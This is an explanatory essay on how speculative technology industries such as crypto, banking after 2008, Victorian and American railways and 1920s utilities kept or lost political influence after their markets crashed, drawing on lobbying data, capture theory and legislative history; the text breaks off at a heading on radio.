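# How speculative technology industries keep political influence after their markets crash

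## How industries gain political influence, and what a market crash can do to it

New technologies have often drawn far more investment than their early earnings could justify. Railways did so in Britain and the United States in the nineteenth century, radio and electric utilities in the 1920s, internet companies in the late 1990s and cryptocurrency ("crypto") around 2021. During each boom, the companies and their backers gained political allies, favourable laws and access to the officials who regulated them. After prices collapsed, how much of this influence survived varied widely by industry.

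Crypto is the most recent case. FTX, a trading platform whose founder had been among the largest donors in American politics, went bankrupt in November 2022, and for a time politicians treated the whole industry as a liability. In July 2025, less than three years after the bankruptcy, President Donald Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry had wanted. It sets federal rules for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

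### The channels of influence

A boom is a period in which the market value of an industry's companies or assets rises quickly, largely because buyers expect it to keep rising. A crash is a large, fast fall in that value, whether or not people keep using the industry's products. For example, a railway can carry more passengers every year while its shareholders lose most of their money. It can still have political influence after the crash because its employees and the residents of towns that depend on it vote.

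An industry's political coalition consists of the companies, investors, trade groups, politicians, officials and voters who act together for its policy aims. Members may have different goals, so a crash can drive some away and leave others in place. For example, a founder may want a licence, while a senator wants only a factory in the home state.

Lobbying is paid work to influence legislators or officials. US law requires lobbyists to disclose it, and the legal definition covers research and preparation for a contact with an official as well as the contact itself. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, put total US lobbying spending at about nine times campaign contributions. Companies can also lobby jointly through a trade association, which represents an industry and spreads the cost among its members. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise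 and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Corporations may give directly to super PACs but not to candidates for federal office.

Industries gain influence through money and also through the "revolving door", the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industries those posts oversee. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) expects the lobbyists who work to loosen financial rules after a crisis to be former regulators, whose approach will be "friendly, helpful and well-informed".

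Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is made or enforced to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of it in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries commonly seek regulation because the state can subsidise them, keep out new competitors and hold up prices, and that political parties supply it in return for votes and money. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought scholars used the term too loosely. Under their stricter definition, capture exists only where an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from that standard, that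 the industry wanted the shift, and that it acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

Few historical cases fully meet that burden of proof. A law that pleases an industry may have passed because legislators sincerely thought it wise. Influence is easier to establish than capture, so a comparison across two centuries has to rest mostly on evidence of influence.

### Five measures of influence

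Five measures allow such a comparison. Each has its own kind of record, and each record has a blind spot.

| Measure | Record that shows it | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on politics | Lobbying reports and campaign finance filings | Spending below the reporting threshold; grants to think tanks |
| Access to officials | Agency meeting logs, official calendars, moves between industry and government | Private conversations; what the official did afterwards |
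| Old favourable laws kept | The statute book; failed repeal bills | Laws that stay in force but lose their practical value |
| New favourable laws won | Enacted laws, set beside what the industry had asked for | Laws that would have passed anyway |
| Unwanted rules blocked | Defeated bills, withdrawn or unfinished rules, court rulings | Proposals that officials never dared to make |

Industries' access to officials is much better documented for recent years. Officials seldom had to disclose informal contacts made before they proposed a rule, until several financial agencies began publishing theirs in 2010. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has a page called *External Meetings* that lists who attended and which rule they discussed. The Los Angeles Times used the new disclosures in *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists' efforts to shape it* to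 count 18 meetings between lobbyists and officials on a single day, September 28. Historians studying the older industries must work from votes, letters and the findings of official inquiries.

Measures of political influence may not move together. An industry under threat may spend more than ever on lobbying because it is losing, so a rise in lobbying after a crash could reflect either strength or alarm. The only way to tell is to look at the laws and rules that follow.

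### Why influence might outlast a crash

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why a few companies can have more political influence than millions of customers. People who would share in a benefit whether or not they helped to win it are tempted to let others do the work. The temptation is weaker in a small group, because one member's share may be large enough to justify the effort. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $100 million each and saves 100 million customers $10 each. Each side has $1 billion at stake, but every bank has reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any customer has reason even to write a letter. Olson called a large group like these customers a latent group. His argument doesn't depend on high share prices, and a crash that wipes out small firms and leaves a few big ones may even make the survivors easier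 to organise.

The effort of getting started also matters. A company new to lobbying has to find the right lobbyists, teach them its business and win the trust of legislators. Kerr and colleagues asked whether this initial effort keeps companies in politics once they have made it. They matched lobbying reports with the accounts of 3,260 listed US companies for every year from 1998 to 2006. Only about 10% of the companies lobbied, but a company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next. In a typical year, 96% of the spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

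Such persistence proves little by itself, since a big defence contractor might lobby every year whatever it had done previously. Kerr and colleagues therefore modelled the decision. In simplified form, a company that has never lobbied will start only if

π + δ(V₁ − V₀) ≥ F

where π is the extra profit that lobbying brings this year and F is the one-time cost of entry. The middle term is the value of having an operation already in place next year: V₁ is what the company expects to be worth if it lobbies now, V₀ what it expects if it does not, and δ discounts the future. For a company that lobbied last year, F drops out, and the left side need only be zero or more.

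If a crash cut the value of lobbying from above F to between F and zero, newcomers would stay out, but every established lobbyist would still find it worth continuing.

The estimates support the idea that lobbying in one year itself makes a company more likely to lobby the next. One method, which controlled for company size, research spending, import competition and the year, gave an estimated increase of 44 percentage points in the probability of lobbying. Kerr and colleagues expect this figure to be too low. Another method gave an estimate of 65 points.

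They then studied a change that companies had not brought about themselves, the 2004 fall in the yearly cap on H-1B visas, which let US employers hire foreign specialists in fields such as engineering. Laws passed in 1998 and 2000 had raised the cap to 195,000 and set the date in 2004 when it would return to 65,000. Among 171 large companies with many patents, the share that lobbied on skilled immigration doubled from 6% in 2003 to 12% in 2004. Half of the companies that lobbied on the subject in 2004 had not done so the year before, but all of them had already lobbied on other issues. Almost all the companies that relied on the visa but had no lobbying operation did not lobby on the issue. In the full sample of 3,260 companies, only Nike lobbied on it in 2004–2006 after not lobbying at all in the previous three years.

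This persistence may not carry over to a crash, for two reasons. First, the sample includes only companies with complete accounts for all nine years, so it leaves out any that went bankrupt, and crashes cause bankruptcies. Second, companies that keep lobbying often change what they lobby about. Of those that lobbied in two successive years, 60% changed their list of issues, so a company may keep its Washington office but stop lobbying for the product that crashed.

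### Why a crash might end it

The opposite prediction starts from public attention. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that a crisis pushes an obscure subject to the top of the news, and legislators who want re-election must be seen to act. They have no time to find out what went wrong, so they take up proposals that advocates had ready, often for some other purpose. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, connects this to Olson in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that a crisis encourages "political entrepreneurs", meaning politicians and campaigners who see a career or a cause in reform, to take on the work and expense of organising a latent group for a while, such as the customers in the example above.

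The title of Ribstein's *Bubble Laws* (2003) became a label for statutes passed in response to market crashes. Critics hold that Congress passes such laws in a panic and invariably gets them wrong. Defenders disagree, but both sides accept that for a time after a crash, Congress can pass laws over an industry's opposition.

Gerding (2013) argues in *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* that asset bubbles weaken financial regulation just as markets overheat and the risk of a crisis rises sharply, and that the weaker rules then feed the bubble. If this also holds for technology industries, an industry will often have its most generous laws when its market crashes, and so have the most to lose.

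### The regulatory sine curve

Coffee combined the two predictions in a pattern he called the regulatory sine curve. Rules tighten after a crisis, when public anger overcomes Olson's small groups, and loosen as public attention fades and those groups win again. He wrote in 2012 that the passage of a reform is followed by "increasingly equivocal implementation", tepid enforcement and finally erosion of the law itself.

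Coffee traces the curve back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when shares in a British trading company soared and collapsed and Parliament restricted the founding of companies. That example fits badly because Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, some months before the collapse. Coffee also notes that the South Sea Company supported the Act to get rid of competitors, so it looks more like an example of Stigler's theory than the result of a public revolt. The US banking and securities laws that followed the 1929 crash fit the pattern better, and they stayed largely unchanged until the 1980s.

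Coffee's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Barack Obama signed on July 21, 2010, after the worst US financial crisis since the 1930s. The 848-page law put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including tests of how they would fare in another crisis. It gave the job of protecting borrowers to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Volcker Rule barred banks from trading securities for their own profit and limited their stakes in hedge funds. Section 956 required regulators to curb bonuses that reward reckless risks.

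Much of this legislation told regulators to write rules later. Romano's (2014) *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* counts 398 required rulemakings. She argues elsewhere that delegation on that scale suits legislators because they can take credit if the rules work and blame the agency if they fail. Delegation also moved the political contest from Congress, where the public had been watching, to the regulatory agencies.

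Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) used the agencies' new meeting logs to count contacts about the Volcker Rule from July 2010 until regulators published the proposed rule in October 2011. Financial institutions had 351 contacts. Those likely to argue the other side had 31, of which 19 were with unions, campaign groups and researchers, and 12 were with Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors or their staffs. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. Financial companies, their trade groups and their law firms together accounted for 93.1% of all contacts.

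These figures count each organisation present, so one meeting can appear many times. One meeting in April 2011 between the main securities trade association and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) included representatives of 27 institutions. The campaigners' total is inflated in the same way, and four of their five contacts with the SEC came from one meeting.

Regulators received about 8,000 letters, but 91% were copies of one form letter. Letters that individuals composed themselves averaged 86 words. Most were angry, and few discussed the rule's actual wording. Trade groups' letters averaged about 4,000 words. Hedge funds pressed for a narrow reading of the rule that would let banks keep investing in them. Krawiec had expected a split within finance, since hedge funds might have welcomed a rule that drove banks out of their business. She cautions that her data show how much effort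 groups put into lobbying but not how far it succeeded.

Banks kept lobbying after regulators proposed the Volcker Rule. By the time five agencies adopted the final rule on December 10, 2013, the five most active banks had met regulators at least 111 times at three agencies alone, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule?* (2013). The rule took effect in July 2015, five years after the Act. Other rules took longer. At the Act's fourth anniversary, Romano reports, regulators had missed 45% of the 280 deadlines set by Congress and had not proposed 24% of the required rules. She attributes the delay partly to the number and difficulty of the rules and partly to intensive lobbying.

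In December 2014, Congress began to cut the Dodd-Frank Act by repealing most of Section 716, which would have forced banks to move some of their swaps trading out of the units that hold federally insured deposits. Swaps are contracts whose payments depend on things such as interest rates or commodity prices. The repeal was part of a spending bill that the government needed to stay open. The New York Times had reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House bill with the same aim.

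In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold for strict supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, in stages, with some support from both parties. The change released about two dozen banks from that supervision. Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low, but he worries about the size of the jump, because Countrywide, the largest lender in the risky mortgages behind the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two figures. The same law exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets from the Volcker Rule, and regulators proposed to loosen the rule for the rest.

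Regulators drafted bonus rules in 2011 and again in 2016 but adopted neither version. Coffee considers this the most important defeat, and because it came before Trump took office, he does not think one president explains the retreat. He attributes it instead to the public never having a clear idea of who the villain was. Americans understood Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Coffee writes that nobody could conceivably have sought to repeal the regulation of mutual funds after it. A leverage ratio for large banks did not provoke the same feeling. The banks could also argue that looser rules meant easier credit, which borrowers of every political view like.

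### What the critics answer, and what survived

Romano draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Her "Iron Law" of financial regulation holds that Congress passes bad laws in a crisis and then finds them very hard to undo, so they accumulate with each crisis. The separation of commercial from investment banking, enacted in 1933, lasted until 1999, although by her account there had long been substantial agreement that it was flawed. On this view, an industry that loses during a crisis keeps losing afterward, and what looks like capture is often the slow correction of a bad law.

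Coffee and Romano disagree most sharply over a clause of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that makes auditors check a company's internal controls. Congress passed the act after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Coffee says that officials and Congress quickly cut the clause back, citing an easing of the audit standard in 2006 and an exemption for young companies in 2012. Romano says that it took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms. Both are right about the events, but Coffee is looking at how officials applied the law, while Romano is looking at its text, which can change only with the agreement of both chambers of Congress and usually the president. The difference matters for measuring influence because an industry can win looser rules while the statute it opposed remains in force.

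Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, under which a crisis law lapses unless Congress renews it after some years. She thinks lobbying might be less intense if the losers knew Congress would reconsider the law. *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) reports two objections from Coffee, that financial institutions could capture the review and that agencies correct the flaws in crisis laws over time anyway. The first objection follows from his curve, because the public would have stopped paying attention by the time a law came up for renewal. The industry could then end the law by preventing a renewal vote, whereas now it has to win a vote to repeal it.

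Romano has since tested her law on a longer record. In *Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?"* (2024), the economist Francesco Trebbi remarked that the law "sets a high bar", since it is true only if Congress always legislates after a financial crisis and always adds regulation. The crash of a technology industry may not count as a financial crisis in Romano's sense, and the law would be harder to confirm for such crashes. After the crypto crash of 2022, the first major federal crypto statute was one the industry had asked for.

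Much of Dodd-Frank was still in force when Coffee wrote in late 2018. The largest banks remained under strict supervision, and the Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The House had voted to abolish the Volcker Rule, but the Senate had not. The consumer bureau still existed, though Coffee called it weak and muted. He thought the remaining rules were clearly better than those before 2010.

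He also mentions that bank shares had never been higher. It is therefore hard to say what restored the banks' influence, because public attention faded over the same years in which the industry's wealth returned. The government had also rescued the largest banks in 2008, so the institutions that met most often with regulators in 2011 were mostly ones that had existed before the crisis. A young technology industry can rarely count on such a rescue, and its leading companies may fail before the public loses interest.

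## Railways after the crashes of the 1840s and 1873

The British government did not rescue the railway companies of the 1840s, and many of those founded in the boom went bankrupt or sold out to rivals. Yet more railway directors sat in the House of Commons twenty years after the crash than during the boom. In the United States, the railroads that ran to the Pacific went bankrupt repeatedly but still had allies in Congress.

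### The Railway Mania in Parliament

A British railway company needed a private Act of Parliament to build a line. The Act let the company take land from unwilling owners and run its track across public roads. In return, Parliament capped its tolls. Investors put up their money on these terms, and *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) shows that many people regarded a private Act as a contract that no later Parliament should alter at the company's expense.

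Applications to build railways multiplied during the Railway Mania of 1844–46, when low interest rates and a simpler law on forming companies encouraged promoters. Parliament received almost 720 railway bills in its 1845 and 1846 sessions and approved about half of them. Many of the members deciding on these bills had money in railways. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found about a quarter of all MPs on the subscriber lists for new lines.

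Geoffrey Alderman's standard history, *The Railway Interest* (1973), counts 86 MPs who were railway directors in 1847. A blogger who built a database of 1,300 directors from a directory of that year found only 60, or 9% of the House, in *Railway Directors in Parliament* (2012). The blogger suspects that Alderman counted some men more than once because they sat on several boards. George Hudson, the MP for Sunderland, for example, chaired four companies.

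Parliament tried to stop MPs from judging railway bills in which they or their constituents had an interest. Local members had previously sat on the committees that judged private bills, and these committees had around 120 members, according to UK Parliament. In 1844 a committee chaired by William Gladstone, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade and a future prime minister, proposed that five MPs judge each group of competing lines. Each had to declare that neither he nor his constituents had an interest in them. However, two MPs on different committees could still approve each other's railways, a practice known as logrolling.

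Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, estimated how common it was for MPs to exchange favours on railway committees. They recorded which railways each MP had invested in and which would cross his constituency, then compared these interests with committee membership to find every pair or trio of MPs who could have made such an exchange. In 1846, for example, Viscount Pollington, the MP for Pontefract, sat on the committee judging a line through Guildford. Ross Mangles, the MP for Guildford, had invested several thousand pounds in that line and sat on the committee judging a line through Pontefract. Both lines were approved. Companies had fixed their routes and signed up their first investors before MPs received their committee places, so MPs could not have chosen their investments with a trade in mind.

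The statistical model gives each MP a success rate, the share of his railways that won approval. It then estimates ρ, which measures how far that rate rose with the success rates of the MPs he could trade with. If nobody traded, ρ should be zero. It averaged 0.825 for 1845 and 0.55 for 1846. Since one favour invites another, the number of extra approvals for each MP with a chance to trade is

ρλN / (1 − (ρλ)²)

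where N is the average number of possible partners and λ the average weight of each partner in the model. In 1845, N was 3.7 and λ was 0.27, which gives 0.87 extra approvals for each of 42 MPs. That comes to about 36 railways, or 34% of those approved that year. The same calculation for 1846 gives about 37 railways, or 16%. Over the two years, logrolling accounts for nearly a quarter of the lines approved.

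This is indirect evidence, because the committees did not report how individual members voted. MPs might have both invested in and approved good railways. The researchers could check this for 1845, when engineers at the Board of Trade recommended for or against each project, and taking those recommendations into account changed the results little. They could not do the same for 1846, because MPs had objected so strongly to the engineers' advice that the Board offered none that year, which was itself a political victory for the promoters.

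The vote trades cost investors money. Shares in companies that MPs could have approved through logrolling sold at a discount of about 31% to those of comparable companies, or 16% after adjusting for shares that investors had only partly paid for. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage put the total loss at between a third of 1% and 1% of Britain's GDP. Some of that money went to contractors and landowners, so the country did not lose all of it.

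### The British railway interest after the crash

Campbell and Turner's index of railway shares peaked at 1,984 on August 8, 1845, and fell 66% to its low of 673 on April 19, 1850. Of the companies approved in 1846, 82% had not opened any of their route by March 1848, but construction continued. By 1858 Britain had about 8,000 miles of railway, and that year Parliament passed more than seventy railway Acts, almost all for individual companies, according to an article quoted by the railway blogger Farnworth.

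The crash did not lead to a major reform like the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 crisis. In 1846 the government had set up a separate department, the Commissioners of Railways, but gave it no new powers and abolished it in 1851 to save money. A parliamentary committee recommended in 1852–53 that Parliament discourage mergers, but the London and North Western and the Great Western together absorbed 52 other companies between 1850 and 1875. Railway companies were also better organised than during the boom, and by 1861 they had a stable trade association.

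The number of railway directors in the Commons also grew. Alderman counted between 106 and 132 at any given time from 1868 to 1879, up to about a fifth of the House. This peak came after two crashes, those of the 1840s and 1866, the second of which bankrupted several railway companies. Contemporaries called these MPs and their allies in the Lords the "railway interest". Party leaders often let members vote as they wished on railway questions, which made a bloc of this size valuable.

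The railway interest's biggest success was outlasting Gladstone's Railway Regulation Act of 1844. His select committee had proposed that the state should be able to cut a prosperous line's fares, or buy the line, 15 years after Parliament authorised it. The companies had a say in the plan from the start. In Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one MP complains that five of the members named to the committee were railway directors. The companies still disliked the result, and an opponent of the bill said during the debate that many of the most influential companies opposed it.

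The Act that passed was much weaker. The waiting period became 21 years, and the government could revise a line's charges only if its profits exceeded 10% a year. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1844*, in the Irish Statute Book, also barred the government from giving a company notice until Parliament had voted the money. Lines authorised before 1844 were exempt. When the government brought in another bill to regulate railways in 1847, opponents argued that it would break the contract made in Gladstone's Act, which the companies had fought, as the debate on the *Railways Bill* records.

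By 1865, when the first lines became eligible for purchase under the Act, Gladstone was Chancellor of the Exchequer. He told a colleague privately that the companies "were becoming powers in the state", and he persuaded the prime minister to appoint a royal commission on buying them. The commission reported in 1867 that the purchase power was unworkable. Many railways combined stretches of track from before and after 1844, and the state could buy only the newer ones. The companies had not kept their accounts on a common basis, as the Act required, so nobody could tell which had earned 10%. Bailey notes that the commission showed no enthusiasm for prosecuting the companies.

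Few companies would have earned enough for the government to lower their fares in any case. By 1865 the average return was about 4%, far below the level at which the government could intervene. That threshold was meant to limit profits during a boom, and it had looked reasonable in 1844, when the leading lines were paying shareholders 6% to 10%.

Bailey blames the Act's failure on the railway lobby and the Victorian belief in private property, which are hard to separate. State purchase also lost its main champion, Gladstone. In 1873, when the Commons voted 197 to 65 against buying the Irish railways, Gladstone, by then prime minister, said that only something close to "a rigid necessity" could justify the state going into business. No government ever used the purchase power, although a Glasgow MP was still asking the House to consider it in 1888, in the debate that is the source for Gladstone's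 words (Hansard, *Government Control of Railways*).

The part of the 1844 Act that worked obliged passenger companies to run at least one train each weekday that stopped at every station and carried third-class passengers under a roof for no more than a penny a mile. The companies avoided limits on their profits but still had to provide this service.

The railway interest shrank later, when no share crash could explain it. Alderman counted 65 to 79 railway directors in the Commons in the 1890s and 34 to 50 in the following decade. Bailey attributes the decline to the extension of the vote. An Act of 1888 made the companies submit new schedules of maximum charges. When they raised many rates to the new limits, Parliament passed another Act in 1894 that required them to justify increases.

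### Land, bonds and bribes in the United States

Between 1850 and 1871, the U.S. Congress granted railroads about 130 million acres of public land. It also lent the companies building the first line to the Pacific $16,000 in government bonds for each mile of track on flat ground and $48,000 for each mile in the mountains. The companies could sell the bonds for cash but had to repay the government later.

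The Union Pacific, which built the eastern part of that line, became the centre of the Crédit Mobilier scandal. Crédit Mobilier was a construction company controlled by the railroad's leading shareholders. They had the railroad pay the company inflated prices, so they profited from building the line even if it never made money. Oakes Ames, a Massachusetts congressman and one of those shareholders, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress in 1867 and 1868 for much less than they were worth, and some members paid for them out of the dividends.

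The New York Sun exposed the arrangement in September 1872. The House censured Ames and one other member in February 1873 but expelled nobody. Its investigators concluded that James Garfield, an Ohio congressman, had agreed to take ten shares. Garfield denied it, and voters elected him president in 1880.

Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had been struggling to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railroad, closed on September 18, 1873, seven months after the censure. The New York Stock Exchange then shut for ten days, and by a commonly cited count, 89 of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt. The political reaction against the railroads had begun before the crash. Congress made its last land grant to a railroad in 1871, and Illinois passed laws against unfair railroad rates that year and in May 1873.

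Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin followed in 1874 with laws setting maximum rates or creating commissions to set them. These Granger laws were named after the Grange, a farmers' organisation, although merchants also campaigned for them. The railroads sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1877. They had more success with state legislators, arguing that rate laws were scaring away investors, which was a powerful argument during a depression. By 1878 all three states had repealed their laws or replaced them with weaker ones. This fits Coffee's regulatory sine curve, except that public anger began before the crisis.

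In Washington, the railroads kept old favours more easily than they won new ones. The Northern Pacific finished its line years after the deadline but kept its land grant, the largest given to any railroad. Thomas Scott lobbied through the 1870s for a federal guarantee of his Texas and Pacific line's bonds, but failed, partly because Collis Huntington of the rival Southern Pacific lobbied against him. In 1878 Congress passed the Thurman Act, which required the companies that had borrowed government bonds to start setting money aside to repay them. The companies had opposed the act, and their court challenge to it also failed.

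The historian Richard White explains this combination of commercial weakness and political strength in *Railroaded* (2011). He argues that promoters built the transcontinental lines before there was enough traffic to support them, using public credit and borrowed money. The companies ran badly and often failed, while the men in charge grew rich from construction contracts and trading in the companies' securities. Such businesses needed politicians more than profitable ones did. At first they needed land and loans, and later they needed Congress to be patient about their debts and refuse to help their competitors. They paid lobbyists and newspapermen and cultivated "friends" in office. White considers them pioneers of modern corporate lobbying.

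In White's account, a crash can increase an industry's effort to influence government, because its companies have little else to rely on. His evidence comes mainly from the western lines, which depended heavily on subsidies, and the argument is weaker for eastern railroads with plenty of freight. His view that the country built the western lines too early is also contested. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated in 1960 that the Union Pacific had brought the country a high return, even though investors at the time had good reason to avoid it.

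### Who wanted the Interstate Commerce Act?

In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the Wabash case that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed state lines. On February 4, 1887, President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act, the first federal law to regulate the rates of an entire private industry. It required "reasonable and just" charges and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to hear complaints. It also banned pooling, in which competing railroads agreed to share traffic or revenue, and restricted charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line.

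The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads had wanted federal regulation. Their private agreements to keep prices up kept collapsing, and state laws threatened their business, so many of their leaders preferred a mild national system. If Kolko was right, the industry had captured the Interstate Commerce Commission, turning regulation to its own ends, before the commission began work.

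The Act's ban on pooling counts against this view. According to *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993), the railroads opposed both the pooling ban and the limit on short-haul prices, and if regulation had to come, they wanted a commission instead of fixed rules enforced by courts. Shippers, the businesses that sent goods by rail, opposed pooling and the commission. They disagreed about short-haul prices because those who sent goods long distances already benefited from competition between lines.

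John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, led the House campaign for strict rules, while the Senate passed a bill by Shelby Cullom of Illinois that was easier on the railroads. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 combined Cullom's commission with Reagan's ban on pooling. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast's *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989) treats the Act as a bargain whose terms depended on the committees that controlled the bills and on the need for a majority in both chambers. Their companion study of railroad share prices, *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, concludes that the public-interest and private-interest explanations are each incomplete and complement each other.

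Poole and Rosenthal doubted that local railroad interests explained how House members voted. They gave each member a position based on his whole voting record, which in practice mainly measured how often he sided with Southern Democrats. On the three closest votes about the Act, these positions correctly classified 91% to 94% of members. The economic measures used by Gilligan and colleagues, such as railroad capital and the value of farmland, correctly classified 73% to 81%.

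On July 30, 1886, the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104. Reagan's bill had the support of 93% of voting members from the former Confederate states, against 5% in New England. Southerners had several reasons to want strict rules, including that Northern investors controlled more and more of their railroads and that one of the few effective pools operated in their region.

These votes are evidence against the strongest version of Kolko's argument. The core supporters of strict regulation in Congress were also hostile to big business on many other issues and had been building their coalition for years. But the votes cannot show who shaped the compromise, and Poole and Rosenthal accept that its economic terms must have involved hard bargaining before any formal vote. The final House vote, 230 to 48 including absent members' declared positions, is even less informative because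 members who wanted very different laws could all support the bill. The 1887 votes also cannot show how the commission behaved afterwards.

The best-known evidence on that question is a letter of December 1892 from Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became US Attorney General a few months later. Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, had suggested trying to get rid of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney advised him to use it instead. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older it got, the more it would see things as the railroads did.

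Olney was describing a commission whose powers the courts had already limited, so his letter is better evidence of how railroads hoped to use the ICC than of who created it. Between 1887 and 1905 the Supreme Court heard 16 cases on ICC orders and decided 15 for the railroads. In 1897 it ruled that the commission had no power to set future rates, a power Congress granted in 1906. For nearly two decades, then, a law that many railroads had opposed did little to control their prices.

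### Accidents and the safety laws

Market crashes did not bring strict economic regulation, but accidents might have been more effective. In Britain, Board of Trade inspectors had examined new lines since 1840, but once a line was open they could mostly only advise the company. By the 1870s they were urging every company to adopt three improvements. Block signalling kept two trains out of the same stretch of track. Interlocking mechanically prevented a clear signal when the points were set against the train. Continuous brakes let the driver stop the whole train, and the automatic kind also stopped any carriages that broke loose.

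Railway companies objected to compulsory safety measures because of the cost and because officials would be interfering with management. Their opponents in government were half-hearted, because the Board of Trade long believed that compulsion would make managers feel less responsible for safety. A derailment at Shipton-on-Cherwell, near Oxford, killed 34 people on Christmas Eve 1874, and a royal commission on railway accidents reported in 1877. Parliament responded in 1878 by making companies report which brakes they used. When another 25 people died at Hexthorpe, near Doncaster, in 1887, companies still did not have to fit automatic brakes.

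On June 12, 1889, a Sunday school excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew divided it to take the front half on first. The brakes on the rear carriages did not work without the engine, so the carriages rolled back down the hill into the next train. The crash killed 80 people, many of them children, and injured about 260. By the end of August, Parliament had passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which let the Board of Trade order block signalling, interlocking and automatic brakes on passenger lines.

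At least 78 railway directors sat in the Commons at the time, but they could not stop the Act. The Armagh accident clearly determined when it passed. Armagh had more effect than earlier accidents partly because its cause was so plain and partly because many large companies had already installed most of the equipment, so they had less reason to resist. 1901 was the first year in which no passenger died in a train accident in the United Kingdom. A single year is weak evidence, and three accidents in 1906 killed more than 60 people, but nothing on the scale of Armagh happened again for a quarter of a century.

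No single disaster like the one at Armagh led to the American law. It was meant mainly to protect railroad workers, who died one or two at a time. To join freight cars, a man stood between them and guided an iron link into a socket as they came together, and many lost fingers, hands or their lives. To slow a freight train, men ran along the roofs turning brake wheels by hand. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress in December 1889 that more than 2,000 railroad employees had been killed at work in a single year and more than 20,000 injured.

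Inventors patented an automatic air brake in 1872 and a practical automatic coupler in 1873, but the railroads had little incentive to buy them for freight trains. Courts usually held that workers had accepted the dangers of the job, so injuries cost employers little. Freight cars also moved between companies, so a new coupler was of limited use until other railroads adopted a compatible one. The car builders' association agreed on a standard coupler in 1887. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former state railroad commissioner, campaigned for a safety law with support from the railroad unions, and both major parties promised one in 1892. President Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on March 2, 1893. It required railroads to fit automatic couplers and enough air brakes for the engineer to control the train.

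Coupling accidents fell from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to just over 2,000 in 1902, although the railroads employed many more people by then. Railroad work remained dangerous after the Act. More than 4,500 employees died in 1907, when the workforce was about twice as large as in 1889.

Neither railway safety law was passed soon after a market crash. The British Act came more than twenty years after the panic of 1866, and Harrison signed the American one about two months before the Panic of 1893 spread through the stock market. That crash delayed the American law's enforcement. Railroads with about a quarter of the country's track were soon bankrupt, and the companies said they could not afford the new equipment in time. The Interstate Commerce Commission postponed the deadline from January 1898 to August 1900.

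Accidents therefore explain the timing of the British law much better than market crashes do, although several earlier deadly accidents had not led to one. In the United States, steady railway deaths became a political issue only after unions and campaigners organised around them and the government began counting casualties. The figures came from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), whose supervision Olney had called nominal.

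## Radio and electric utilities after 1929

Unlike the railway crashes, the stock market crash of 1929 led to strict and lasting regulation of electric utilities. The crash did not lead to such regulation of radio, although investors had eagerly bought shares in both industries in the 1920s and had lost most of their money in both by 1932. In May 1934 the Senate rejected the proposal that commercial broadcasters feared most. In August 1935 Congress passed a law that broke up most of the large companies controlling the electricity industry.

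The two industries had close ties. General Electric founded Electric Bond and Share, a leading utility holding company, in 1905 and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a leading radio company, in 1919. Merlin Aylesworth ran the utilities' trade association, the National Electric Light Association, until 1926, then became the first president of RCA's broadcasting network, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC). Both industries faced a Democratic Congress under President Franklin Roosevelt, though the Democratic majorities grew in the November 1934 elections, between the two votes.

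### Radio's early victories

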